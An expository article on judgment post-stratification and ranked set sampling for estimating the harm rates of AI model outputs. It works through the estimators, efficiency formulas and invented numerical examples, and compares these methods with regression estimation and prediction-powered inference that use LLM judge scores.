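# Judgment post-stratification for evaluating AI models: can cheap rankings of outputs reduce the number of careful measurements?

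## How a ranked sample of model outputs is taken and analysed

Judgment post-stratification (JPS) is a survey-sampling method for things that take a lot of work to measure but are easy to compare. A surveyor measures every item in a random sample. For each measured item, the surveyor then draws a few more items at random, leaves those unmeasured, and has someone rank the whole group by eye. The surveyor records only the measured item's rank, such as lowest or highest of three. Getting this rank takes much less work than another measurement, and it helps show whether the random sample has too many high or low items.

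A developer may want to know how harmful an AI model's responses are over a month of use. Assessing a single response can take an expert hours, but a glance is often enough to tell which of three responses looks worst. JPS would be useful to the developer if these quick rankings could replace some of the expert assessments.

### Evaluation as a sampling problem

An output is a response or task transcript that the model produces. The population is every output the model would produce under the conditions of interest, and the evaluator can carefully measure only a few of them. A careful measurement might be a harm score from 0 to 10 that an expert gives after rerunning the model's code or checking its chemistry. The evaluator wants to know the distribution of these scores over the whole population, or some feature of it, such as the mean or the proportion of scores that are 6 or higher. *Augmenting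 Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that researchers turned to LLM judges, language models that score or compare other models' outputs, because expert review is slow and expensive.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, so the score on the test is only an estimate of the score on the population. NIST, the US standards institute, later made the same distinction in its *New Report* of February 2026, which separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, where the uncertainty is larger. Someone asking how a model behaves in use nearly always wants to know its accuracy on the wider universe.

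Suppose the evaluator measures a simple random sample of n outputs, in which every output has the same chance of selection, and reports their plain average. If the careful scores have variance σ² in the population, the plain average has variance σ²/n. The square root of this variance, σ/√n, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs measured, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are harmful and each careful measurement takes three hours. With 100 outputs, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 9%. Reducing the standard error to 1.1 points takes 400 outputs, which increases the expert time from 300 hours to 1,200.

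The formula holds only for independent draws. Ten outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten outputs from ten prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping more than tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The rest of this section's arithmetic assumes one output per independently drawn prompt and a population much larger than the sample. For cases where the evaluator measures a sizeable part of a fixed log of outputs, Ozturk's *Statistical inference based on judgment post-stratified samples in finite population* (2016) derives JPS estimates and confidence intervals, and applies them to data from the 2012 US farm census.

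The plain average has another weakness, which Wolfe (2004) describes in *Ranked Set Sampling*. Random sampling gives a representative sample on average, over many repetitions, but the evaluator has only one sample. If it happens to contain too many mild outputs, that guarantee does not help, and the evaluator cannot detect the problem from the careful scores, whether there are nine or ninety.

### The procedure

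JPS gets at the problem by comparing each measured output with fresh ones. Wang, Lim and Stokes (2006), in *A Nonparametric Mean Estimator for Judgment Post-Stratified Data*, set out the basic version, which for model outputs goes like this:

1. Draw n outputs at random from the population and measure each one carefully.
2. For each measured output, draw H−1 further outputs at random and leave them unmeasured. Each measured output now sits in its own set of H outputs, and H is the set size.
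3. Give each set to a ranker, a person or an LLM judge, who orders it from least to most harmful without measuring anything. The ranker works from a proxy, such as how harmful an output appears on a quick reading.
4. Record the rank of the measured output in its set, from 1 for the mildest to H for the worst. Discard the rest of the ordering.
5. Sort the careful scores into groups by rank. All the measured outputs with the same rank form a rank stratum.
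6. Average the scores within each rank stratum, then take the plain average of those H stratum means.

In symbols, if ȳ₁ is the mean careful score of the outputs with rank 1, ȳ₂ the mean for rank 2, and so on, then

JPS mean = (ȳ₁ + ȳ₂ + … + ȳ_H) / H.

With n = 100 and H = 5, the ranker has to skim 500 outputs in sets of five, and 400 of them never get a careful measurement. The method makes sense only where skimming an output takes far less effort than measuring it.

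Step 6 gives every stratum the same weight, however many measured outputs it holds, because a measured output is equally likely to receive any rank. Suppose the ranker receives three outputs, shuffled and unlabelled, all drawn from the same population by the same kind of random draw. One of them has a careful score, but the ranker can't see the score or tell which output has it. Under this blind ranking, nothing distinguishes the measured output from the other two, so it's equally likely to be ranked first, second or third. With sets of size H, the chance of each rank is 1/H.

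The argument holds even if the ranker is poor. One who sorts by length, or at random, still puts the measured output first a third of the time. But the ranker must be unable to tell which output was measured, because one who can tell could move it up or down and bias the estimate. In practice the evaluator would shuffle each set and remove any traces of the measurement, such as an expert's notes. Shuffling matters for LLM judges too. If the measured output always came first in the prompt, a judge biased towards first items would favour it.

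The evaluator therefore knows in advance that each rank stratum makes up 1/H of the population. Ordinary post-stratification needs outside data to establish such shares. For example, a pollster who knows from the census that half of all adults are women, and who finds 60% women in a sample, can reweight the answers to match. No such census exists for the harmfulness of model outputs, so the evaluator uses the rank strata instead. When the sample's shares differ from 1/H, the equal weights in step 6 correct them. The estimate is unbiased even when the ranker makes mistakes, though mistakes reduce the gain.

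A rank stratum may be empty. With n = 9 and H = 3, this happens about 8% of the time; with n = 9 and H = 5, it happens more than half the time. *Some Theoretical Results Concerning non-Parametric Estimation by Using a Judgment Poststratification Sample* (Dastbaravarde, Arghami and Sarmad, 2012) describes the standard remedy, which is to average over the non-empty strata. A ranker may also be unable to separate two outputs. Wang and colleagues handle this by having the ranker give the measured output a probability for each rank. If the ranker gives one half to rank 2 and one half to rank 3, the output's careful score counts as half an observation in each of those strata. The same arithmetic combines several rankers who disagree.

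### Nine outputs, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator measures nine outputs on the 0-to-10 harm scale and has a ranker rank each one against two unmeasured outputs. So n = 9 and H = 3, and the ranker skims 27 outputs in all.

| Rank in set | Careful scores | Stratum mean | Weight in plain mean | Weight in JPS mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mildest) | 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
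| 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 3 (worst) | 6, 8 | 7 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The nine scores add up to 25, so the plain mean is 25/9, or 2.78. The JPS mean is (1 + 3 + 7)/3, or 3.67.

The plain mean and the JPS mean differ only because of the ranks. Under blind ranking, the evaluator expects three of the nine measured outputs in each stratum, but five looked milder than both of their companions and only two looked worse than both. Compared with 18 fresh outputs from the same population, the measured sample therefore appears to contain too many mild outputs. The JPS mean reduces the weight of the rank 1 outputs from more than half, as in the plain mean, to a third, which raises the estimate.

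The same reweighting works for any feature of the distribution. Azizi Kouhanestani, Zamanzade and Goli (2024), in *Statistical Inference on the Cumulative Distribution Function using Judgment Post Stratification*, study the estimate of the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the population at or below each possible score. The estimate is the unweighted average of that share across the rank strata. In the example, no output in the lower two strata scores 6 or more, and both outputs in the top stratum do. The JPS estimate of the prevalence of such scores is therefore (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 33%, while the plain count gives two out of nine, or 22%.

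The JPS estimate of 3.67 may not be closer to the truth than the plain mean of 2.78. The plain mean has an estimated standard error of 0.88, about the size of the correction. Two outputs, the 6 and the 8, carry a third of the weight in the JPS estimate, and if they happen to be unusually bad for their rank, the correction overshoots. A 5-2-2 split is not unusual either, since with nine outputs some stratum ends up with five or more about 43% of the time. JPS does better than the plain mean over many samples when the ranks carry real information about the scores. They seem to in this sample, since the stratum means rise from 1 to 3 to 7. If the ranker had been guessing, the three means would tend to differ only by chance, and the reweighting would have added noise.

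A rank is a position within one small set and has no absolute meaning. An output that deserves a 1 on the harm scale can get rank 3 if the other two outputs in the set deserve a 0. The evaluator therefore can't infer harm scores from the ranks and still has to measure harm.

### The older design

JPS grew out of ranked set sampling (RSS), a method from agriculture. McIntyre (1952), in *A method for unbiased selective sampling, using ranked sets*, wanted to estimate the yield of pastures. Measuring a plot meant cutting and weighing its growth, but an experienced person could look at a few plots and say which carried the most. McIntyre proposed ranking the plots in several random sets before cutting, then measuring the highest-ranked plot from one set, the second highest from another, and so on down to the lowest from the last set. Halls and Dell named the method in 1966, according to guidance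 from the US environmental regulator, EPA (1995). MacEachern, Stasny and Wolfe proposed JPS as a more flexible alternative in *Biometrics* in 2004.

To make nine careful measurements using RSS with sets of three, an evaluator would draw 27 outputs and divide them at random into nine sets. The ranker would rank the outputs within each set. The evaluator would then measure the mildest-looking output from three of the sets, the middle one from three others, and the worst-looking one from the last three. As with JPS, the ranker would read 27 outputs and the evaluator would make nine careful measurements.

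RSS and JPS use the ranks at different points. In RSS the ranks determine which outputs the experts measure, so the ranking must be finished before measurement starts. In JPS the outputs to measure are chosen at random, and the ranking is done during or after measurement. RSS therefore fixes the size of each stratum, whereas in JPS the sizes are random. With n = 9 and H = 3, RSS always puts three outputs in each stratum, but only about 9% of JPS samples split this evenly. Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues expect JPS to be slightly less efficient for this reason. The difference shrinks as the sample grows, and Wang and colleagues report that the two designs are equally efficient in the limit.

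In exchange, the evaluator can drop the ranks later, because the scored outputs in a JPS sample are a simple random sample. If the ranker turns out to be useless, or a colleague needs the careful scores for an unplanned purpose, the standard formulas still apply to the scores alone. The usual standard errors and tests don't fit an RSS sample, because ranking was used to choose which outputs to score. I expect this difference to matter a good deal for AI evaluation, where one batch of expert-scored outputs often has to serve several purposes.

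 Ranks can even go onto an old evaluation, provided that the log still holds unmeasured outputs from the same model and period.

An evaluator who is free to drop the ranks can compute both estimates and report whichever looks better. In the nine-output example, the mean harm could be reported as 2.78 or 3.67, and a developer would prefer the lower figure. The evaluator can safely drop the ranks only if that decision doesn't depend on which number looks better, so the rule for dropping them should be settled before the evaluator sees the scores.

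### Use on AI models so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published evaluation of an AI model that uses either JPS or RSS. The closest work in computing is *CPU Simulation with Ranked Set Sampling and Repeated Subsampling* (Ekman, 2026), which estimates how fast a simulated chip runs a long program from short stretches of it, each a million instructions long. Ekman ranked the stretches by their speed on a baseline chip, used the ranks to choose 30, and estimated the speed of other chip designs from those 30. Over 1,000 repetitions, the confidence intervals were up to 50% narrower than with simple random sampling.

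The ranking in that study was unusually good. The order of the stretches barely changed from one chip to the next, and a computer could rank sets of 30, which no human reader could do reliably with transcripts. An AI evaluator might do something similar by ranking prompts according to the careful scores that an earlier version of the model received on them. It is not known whether the order would be as stable between model versions as it is between chips.

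Machine learning researchers have also used RSS to build models. In *Ranked Set Sampling-Based Multilayer Perceptron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to pick the training data for groups of small neural networks, then combined the networks' predictions. Their result doesn't bear on how to audit a model.

Some existing methods for evaluating AI models are closely related to JPS. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) covers stratified sampling to estimate a model's accuracy from fewer human labels. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine LLM judges' predictions with human feedback to rank whole models against each other. JPS instead ranks outputs of a single model, and uses the ranking only to improve an estimate.

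Evaluators could use cheap judgments in several ways. Supporters of JPS argue that ranks make the estimate more precise, leave the random sample intact and require very little of the ranker. Those who prefer scores reply that an LLM judge can rate every output in the population, and that a numerical rating carries more information than a rank among three outputs. Others would use most of the careful measurements on the outputs that look most suspicious, since serious harm is rare. Unbalanced forms of RSS, for which *generalRSS* (2025) provides software, already allow something similar. Sceptics would spend the money on additional careful measurements instead. In their support, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) found that a judge no better than the model under evaluation can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

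## The case for adding ranks to a random sample

The statisticians who developed JPS argue that an evaluator risks almost nothing by adding ranks to a large random sample. Under blind ranking, the estimate stays unbiased even if the ranks are worthless, and it becomes more precise if they are informative. Both claims follow from one identity, which relates the population to its rank strata and holds whether the ranker is good or bad.

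### Why bad ranks cause no bias

Let F(t) be the share of the population with a careful score of t or less, and let F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on be the same share among outputs that receive rank 1, rank 2 and so on in a blind set. Then

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_H(t)] / H.

To derive this, suppose we draw an output at random and put it in a set with H−1 others. The chance that it scores t or less, F(t), equals the chance of rank 1 times F₁(t), plus the chance of rank 2 times F₂(t), and so on up to H. Under blind ranking, each rank has a chance of 1/H, so the identity holds regardless of the ranker's skill.

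Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues call this the fundamental equality. They require the ranking to be consistent, meaning that the ranker follows the same procedure in every set. If an evaluator rewrites an LLM judge's prompt halfway through, rank 3 no longer means the same thing in every set, and the formulas below don't describe the strata correctly. Takahasi and Wakimoto (1968), in *On Unbiased Estimates of the Population Mean Based on the Sample Stratified*, derived the equality for perfect ranking. They also proved that equal weights are the only fixed weights that give an unbiased estimate of the mean for every population.

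The identity carries over to means. If μ is the population mean and μ₁, …, μ_H are the means of the rank strata, then μ is the plain average of the μ's. Dastbaravarde and colleagues use this to prove that the JPS mean is unbiased, including in samples where some strata are empty. Let d be the number of non-empty strata. The JPS mean gives each non-empty stratum a weight of 1/d and each empty one a weight of 0. The proof has three steps:

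1. Hold the ranks fixed. The scores in a stratum are then random draws from that stratum, so the expected value of each stratum's sample mean is its true mean. The expected estimate is the weighted sum of the true stratum means.
2. Let the ranks vary. The weights always add up to 1, and because all ranks are equally likely, every stratum has the same expected weight. That weight must be 1/H.
3. The expected estimate is therefore (μ₁ + … + μ_H)/H, which is μ.

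A sample with no outputs in the top stratum tends to give too low an estimate of the mean, and one with none in the bottom stratum tends to give too high an estimate. Over many samples these errors cancel because the two strata are equally likely to be empty. The same proof covers any weights that depend only on the number of outputs in each stratum and follow the same rule for every stratum. This includes the plain average, which weights each stratum in proportion to its number of outputs.

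### How good ranks reduce the variance

Let v₁, …, v_H be the variances of the careful scores within the rank strata, and σ² their variance in the whole population. The total splits into two parts:

σ² = (v₁ + … + v_H)/H + [(μ₁ − μ)² + … + (μ_H − μ)²]/H.

The v's make up the variance within strata, and the squared differences make up the variance between strata. Delta is the share that lies between strata:

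delta = [(μ₁ − μ)² + … + (μ_H − μ)²] / (Hσ²).

If the ranker guesses, all strata have the same mean and delta is 0. Delta increases as the ranks better separate high scores from low ones.

The plain average can be off because the sample happens to contain too many outputs from one stratum, or because the outputs it contains are unusually high or low for their rank. The JPS mean weights the strata equally, which corrects for the first problem but not the second. In a large sample, its variance is therefore close to (1 − delta)σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the plain average.

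Relative efficiency is the variance of the plain average divided by the mean squared error of the other estimator, with the same number of careful measurements. For the JPS mean in large samples it comes to

relative efficiency = 1 / (1 − delta).

With a delta of 0.5, the efficiency is 2, so 100 measurements with ranks are as precise as 200 without. With a delta of 0.2, the efficiency is 1.25.

Delta can't be negative, so in large samples the efficiency can't fall below 1. Frey and Feeman (2012) report in *Variance estimation using judgment post-stratification* that MacEachern, Stasny and Wolfe proved in 2004 that this is true however the ranker produces the ranks. This is the strongest point in favour of the method. Ozturk adds that ranking requires weaker assumptions about the proxy than the usual ways of using extra information. Regression estimators assume that the proxy and the careful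 score have a linear relationship, whereas ranking only requires that they rise together. A judge that gives every output a harm score between 7 and 8 may still rank outputs well, even though its scores are useless as measurements.

### The ceiling

Delta also has an upper limit, which depends on the set size. Suppose the careful scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the ranker makes no mistakes. The mean score at rank r is then r/(H+1), so with H = 3 the stratum means are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The variance of these H equally spaced means is (H−1)/[12(H+1)], and the variance of the whole population is 1/12. Dividing one by the other gives

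delta = (H − 1)/(H + 1).

According to Dastbaravarde and colleagues, Takahasi and Wakimoto proved that no population has a larger delta and that only a uniform one reaches this value. The large-sample efficiency of JPS is therefore at most (H+1)/2, or 1.5 for pairs, 2 for sets of three and 3 for sets of five. Much earlier, according to a review by Sinha, McIntyre had found that perfect ranking made the mean more efficient by a factor of about (H+1)/2 for typical single-peaked populations.

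The ceiling is a useful check on results that look too good. In the nine-output example, the stratum means were 1, 3 and 7. Estimating delta directly from those nine scores gives 0.88, but the maximum for sets of three is 0.5. The estimated standard error is also implausible. For given stratum sizes n₁, …, n_H, the variance of the JPS mean is (v₁/n₁ + … + v_H/n_H)/H². With the sample variances of 0.5, 0 and 2, the standard error is 0.35, against 0.88 for the plain mean. That would imply an efficiency of more than 6, above the ceiling of 2. The problem is that the middle stratum contains only two outputs, which both happened to score 3, so its estimated variance is zero. An evaluator with two or three outputs per stratum shouldn't trust a standard error calculated this way.

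### What small samples cost

The large-sample formula assumes that every rank stratum holds close to n/H outputs. In small samples the numbers are uneven and some strata may be empty. Dastbaravarde and colleagues derive the exact efficiency for any sample size:

relative efficiency = 1 / [M₁(1 − delta) + M₂ delta].

M₁ and M₂ depend only on n and H. For the plain average, both equal 1, and the efficiency is 1 for any delta. For the JPS mean, M₁ is always above 1, and M₂ is below 1 when the sample has at least three outputs. Ranking therefore slightly increases the within-strata part of the variance and reduces the between-strata part.

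M₁ measures how much unequal weights increase the within-strata part of the variance. It is the expected value of (n/d²) Σ 1/n_r, where the sum is over the non-empty strata. In the nine-output example, the stratum sizes were 5, 2 and 2, and d was 3. That split gives 9 × (1/9) × (1/5 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.2, so if the strata are equally variable, the within-strata part of the variance is 20% larger than it would be with three outputs in each stratum. M₁ averages this quantity over all the splits that could occur.

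M₂ measures how much of the variance between strata remains because of empty strata:

M₂ = [n/(H−1)] × [(1/H)ⁿ⁻¹ + (2/H)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + ((H−1)/H)ⁿ⁻¹].

As n grows, every term in the second bracket shrinks quickly, so M₂ tends to 0, M₁ tends to 1, and the formula tends to 1/(1 − delta).

The next table applies the formulas to ten careful measurements from a normal (bell-shaped) population, with perfect ranking.

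| Set size H | Delta | Large-sample efficiency | Chance of an empty stratum | M₁ | M₂ | Efficiency at n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.15 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.91 | 5% | 1.26 | 0.13 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.77 | 48% | 1.27 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 4.79 | over 99.9% | 1.18 | 0.64 | 1.33 |

Increasing the set size H at first makes the JPS mean more efficient, because a rank among five gives more information about an output than a rank among two. As H grows further, empty strata start to offset this gain. With ten measured outputs and ten possible ranks, three or four strata are typically empty, and the estimate has to leave them out. If H is so large that every measured output has its own stratum, each output gets the same weight and the JPS mean equals the plain average.

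The formula also gives the increase in variance when the ranks are useless. With n = 10, H = 5 and a delta of 0, the variance of the JPS mean is 27% larger than that of the plain average, and delta has to reach about 0.30 before ranking reduces the variance. With n = 100, the increase is about 4%, and a delta of about 0.04 is enough to offset it. So the claim that ranks can do almost no harm holds for an evaluator with a hundred expert-scored outputs, but not for one with ten.

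RSS avoids this penalty because it fixes the stratum sizes in advance. For a normal population and sets of three, Dastbaravarde and colleagues calculate that JPS is 82% as efficient as RSS at n = 15 and 96% at n = 60.

### Choosing the set size

The best set size grows with the sample, since more measurements can fill more strata. For a normal population and perfect ranking, Dastbaravarde and colleagues find these values:

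| Careful measurements | Best H | Relative efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.01 |
| 30 | 8 | 2.52 |
| 50 | 11 | 3.48 |

They recommend similar set sizes for any population that isn't very skewed or heavy-tailed. At n = 50, the best set size for an exponential population, which is moderately skewed, is 12, with an efficiency of 2.58. For a strongly skewed Pareto population, the best set size is 5, with an efficiency of only 1.13. With five measurements from that Pareto population, the plain average beats JPS at every set size.

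These figures are optimistic because they assume that the ranker makes no mistakes and that ranking takes no effort. With H = 11 and 50 measurements, someone has to rank 550 outputs in sets of eleven. Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues recommend sets of three or five if the sample is small or there is any doubt about the ranking. Takahasi and Wakimoto thought two or three would be the practical limit in most cases.

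JPS can require fewer comparisons than RSS for sets of the same size. A ranker using RSS must find the output that holds a particular rank, which can mean sorting the whole set. With JPS, the ranker only needs to compare the measured output with each of the others, so larger sets may be feasible. In Dastbaravarde and colleagues' calculations for 60 measurements from a normal population, JPS with sets of eight is 78% more efficient than RSS with sets of three. With 15 measurements, JPS doesn't match the efficiency of RSS at any set size.

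*Isotonized CDF Estimation from Judgment Post-Stratification Data with Empty Strata* (Wang, Wang and Lim, 2012) describes the pairwise shortcut as sufficient if the ranking is perfect, but an LLM judge's comparisons often aren't. Suppose a judge decided each of two comparisons by tossing a coin. The measured output would win one and lose one half the time, so it would get the middle rank with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. The ranks would no longer be equally likely, and step 2 of the unbiasedness proof would fail. Coin tosses alone wouldn't bias the estimate, because they are unrelated to the scores, but a judge that is partly right and partly erratic can bias it when the scores are skewed. A human reader would also soon notice which transcript appeared in every comparison. It is safer to have the ranker order the whole shuffled set, even though the evaluator will use only one of the ranks.

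### Why skewed scores gain less

Wang and colleagues simulated JPS on six kinds of population with perfect ranking, drawing 5,000 samples for each setting and 20,000 for the lognormal. A lognormal population has many small values and a long tail of large ones, as household incomes do. Four of the populations gave these efficiencies for the JPS mean with sets of five:

| Population | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 100 |
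| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1.48 | 2.34 | 2.90 |
| Normal | 1.43 | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Exponential | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Lognormal | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.52 |

For a normal population, 100 measurements with ranks are as precise as about 269 without them. For a lognormal population, they are as precise as 152, and with only ten measurements the ranks don't help at all. The ranker is equally accurate in every case, and the populations differ only in how much of their variance the ranks can explain.

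Harm scores are likely to behave more like the lognormal population, because most outputs of a deployed model are harmless or nearly so and a few are very bad. In an invented population, 70% of outputs score 0 on the ten-point harm scale, 20% score 1, 7% score 3 and 3% score 9, which gives a mean of 0.68. If a perfect ranker sorts sets of five, breaking ties at random, the mean scores in the five rank strata are 0.00, 0.03, 0.18, 0.69 and 2.50. Delta is 0.32, well below the 0.64 of a normal population. The efficiency is 1.46 in large samples and 1.02 with ten measurements.

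The reason is that the top stratum, the outputs with rank 5, accounts for 84% of the variance that remains within strata. An output gets rank 5 by being the worst of five, and in this population that is a poor guide to how bad it is. About 17% of the outputs with rank 5 score 0, because all five outputs in their set were harmless, and 14% score 9. Additional careful measurements in that stratum would help more than better ranks would, which is why some evaluators prefer to concentrate on the outputs that look most suspicious.

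A developer estimating mean harm therefore shouldn't expect the gains in the normal row. Those figures would be more relevant to a quality that varies smoothly from one output to the next, such as how clearly a model explains its answers.

### Forcing the strata into order

The stratum means should rise with rank if the ranker is any good, but in a small sample they often don't. Wang and colleagues use this to improve the estimate. Their isotonic estimator first adjusts the stratum means so that they never fall from one rank to the next, and then averages the adjusted means with equal weights. Whenever a stratum has a higher mean than the one above it, the procedure pools the two and gives both the average of all their outputs. It repeats this until no mean is out of order. In symbols, the adjusted mean for rank h is

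max over r ≤ h of min over s ≥ h of (the average score of all outputs with ranks r to s).

Among all sequences that never decrease, this one is closest to the original means by least squares, with each stratum weighted by its number of outputs.

In another invented sample of nine outputs, five have rank 1 and a mean score of 1, one has rank 2 and a score of 5, and three have rank 3 and a mean score of 3. The basic JPS mean is (1 + 5 + 3)/3, or 3. But the means for ranks 2 and 3 are out of order, so the isotonic estimator pools their four outputs, which have a mean score of 3.5. The estimate becomes (1 + 3.5 + 3.5)/3, or 2.67. Pooling reduces the weight of the single output with rank 2 from a third of the total to a sixth.

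The adjustment helps most when the strata are small and numerous. For a normal population, it raises the efficiency from 1.43 to 1.78 with H = 5 and n = 10, and from 1.81 to 2.99 with H = 10 and n = 20. It also helps with skewed populations. With H = 5 and n = 10, the efficiency rises from 1.21 to 1.63 for the exponential and from 1.00 to 1.29 for the lognormal. By n = 100 the two estimators are practically identical, because the means of large strata are seldom out of order. Pooling doesn't change the overall estimate when all strata contain the same number of outputs, as in a balanced RSS sample.

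Unlike the basic estimator, the isotonic one assumes that scores in each stratum tend to be at least as high as those in the stratum below. Wang and colleagues argue that this holds for perfect ranking and for many kinds of imperfect ranking. They prove that the isotonic estimate converges to the population mean as the sample grows, which is a weaker guarantee than being unbiased at every sample size. If the stratum means were in exactly the reverse order, the procedure would pool every stratum and return the plain average.

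Frey and Feeman proposed another way to limit the influence of thin strata. They weight each stratum in proportion to n_r/(H n_r + 2), which gives a little less weight to strata with few outputs. In the original nine-output example, this changes the estimate from 3.67 to 3.52. Dastbaravarde and colleagues confirm that these weights improve on the basic ones, by at most 10% and mainly when both the sample and delta are small. The weights depend only on the stratum sizes, so the estimate remains unbiased.

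Ozturk deals with a different source of noise. A measured output's rank depends on which other outputs happen to be drawn for comparison with it. His estimator for finite populations keeps the measured outputs fixed and averages over the ranks they could have received, and it performs better than the usual JPS estimator. A person would find it tedious to rank the same output against many comparison sets, but an LLM judge could do it cheaply.

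### The whole distribution and its spread

An evaluator often wants more than a mean. The share of outputs scoring t or less is itself a mean, of a variable that equals 1 for outputs at or below t and 0 for the rest, so the whole argument above also applies to the JPS estimate of the cumulative distribution function. In large samples the variance of that estimate is close to

[F₁(t)(1 − F₁(t)) + … + F_H(t)(1 − F_H(t))] / (nH),

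where F(t)(1 − F(t))/n is the variance of the plain sample share. Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true distribution at all scores simultaneously, and that its error at any given score is approximately normal in large samples. This gives the evaluator a basis for confidence intervals.

The gain depends on the threshold. In the invented harm population with H = 5 and perfect ranking, the formula gives these efficiencies:

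| Quantity | True share | Large-sample efficiency | Efficiency at n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs scoring 1 or more | 30% | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| Outputs scoring 3 or more | 10% | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| Outputs scoring 9 | 3% | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Ranks make the estimate of how many outputs are harmful at all considerably more precise, but they barely improve the estimate of how many are severely harmful. With ten measurements, they make the estimates for both higher thresholds less precise, though only slightly for scores of 3 or more. Azizi Kouhanestani and colleagues see the same pattern in simulations with a smoothed version of the estimator, where efficiency is highest near the middle of the distribution and lowest at the ends. With n = 10, efficiency falls below 1 near the ends even under perfect ranking, but with n = 300 it stays above 1 throughout for the three symmetric populations they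 tried.

Putting the strata in order also helps here. Wang, Wang and Lim studied samples with at least one empty stratum, which are common in small studies. With H = 3 and n = 6, about 26% of samples have one. Ignoring an empty stratum in effect fills it with the average of the others, so an empty top stratum gets scores that are too low. Wang, Wang and Lim instead fill an empty stratum from its nearest non-empty neighbours. With H = 5, n = 15 and perfect ranking, their best estimator was 39% more efficient than the standard one for a normal population and 35% more efficient for an exponential one, judged over the whole distribution.

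Evaluators may also want to know the variance of the scores, σ². Two models can have the same mean harm score while one produces far more extreme outputs, and anyone planning a second evaluation needs σ² to decide how many outputs to measure. An evaluator could estimate σ² by using JPS to estimate the mean of the squared scores and then subtracting the square of the JPS mean. Dastbaravarde and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average in small samples, by exactly the variance of the JPS mean.

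Frey and Feeman build a better estimator of σ² from the squared differences between pairs of measured outputs. Half the average squared difference between two random outputs is σ². Two random outputs fall in the same rank stratum with probability 1/H and in different strata with probability (H−1)/H. To be unbiased however the sample splits across the strata, the estimator must therefore give pairs from different strata H−1 times as much total weight as pairs from the same stratum. Samples rarely contain pairs in exactly this ratio, but the ranks can be used to correct the imbalance.

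The improvement is much smaller for the variance than for the mean. With H = 3, perfect ranking and strata of 11, 10 and 9 outputs, the estimator is 5% more efficient than the ordinary sample variance for a normal population and 3% more efficient for an exponential one. The largest gain in the comparisons was about 20%. If the ranks are random, the estimator is only 0.2% less efficient than the sample variance in the same setting.

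## The case for using automatic scores instead of ranks

An LLM judge that can rank five outputs can usually also give each of them a harm score, and it can then score every output in the log. This is often cheap. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, had LLMs judge the results of 60,000 shopping searches, which cost $946 with one model and $79 with a smaller one. People who prefer scores argue that JPS wastes most of this information. A rank doesn't show whether the worst output in a set was slightly or far worse than the next, and JPS makes no use of outputs that were never put in a set.

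Proponents of automatic scores still rely on a random sample of careful measurements, and use the scores to correct for chance differences between that sample and the full set of outputs. They don't propose to report the judge's average as the answer, because it can be far off. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Suppose a judge has the error rates used in the paper's simulations, so that it flags 90% of harmful outputs but also 30% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are harmful, the judge flags 33% of them all. Scoring more outputs makes that figure more precise but no closer to 5%.

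### Correcting the sample mean with scores

Survey statisticians have long done this with regression estimation. Let ȳ be the mean careful score of the n measured outputs, s̄ the mean judge score of the same outputs, and S̄ the mean judge score of everything in the pool. Then

regression estimate = ȳ + b(S̄ − s̄),

where b is the slope of the careful score on the judge score. In the nine-output example, the careful scores had a mean of 2.78. Suppose that the judge's scores average 3.4 for those nine outputs and 4.0 for the whole log, and that each extra point from the judge goes with 1.2 extra points from the expert. The sample looks milder than the log, so the estimate rises to 2.78 + 1.2 × 0.6, or 3.50. JPS made a similar correction, to 3.67, for the same reason.

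Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more general framework that also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a mean, with N further outputs that only the judge has scored, the estimate in its current form is

PPI estimate = λS̄ + (ȳ − λs̄),

where S̄ is now the mean judge score of those N outputs. The first term is the judge's average, multiplied by a weight λ. The bracket measures how far the judge is off on outputs that the expert has also scored. Rearranging gives ȳ + λ(S̄ − s̄), which is the regression estimate with λ as the slope.

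*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, even when the judge is biased. The measured outputs and the rest of the pool come from the same population, so S̄ and s̄ have the same expected value and λ(S̄ − s̄) averages to zero. A bad ranker likewise causes no bias in JPS. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the measured outputs come from a different population than the scored ones. JPS has the same weakness if the comparison outputs come from a different population.

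PPI can also leave the random sample intact, as JPS does, because the evaluator can add the scores after measuring.

### The weight that protects against a poor judge

The variance of the PPI estimate has two parts, which *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives for a more general version of the method:

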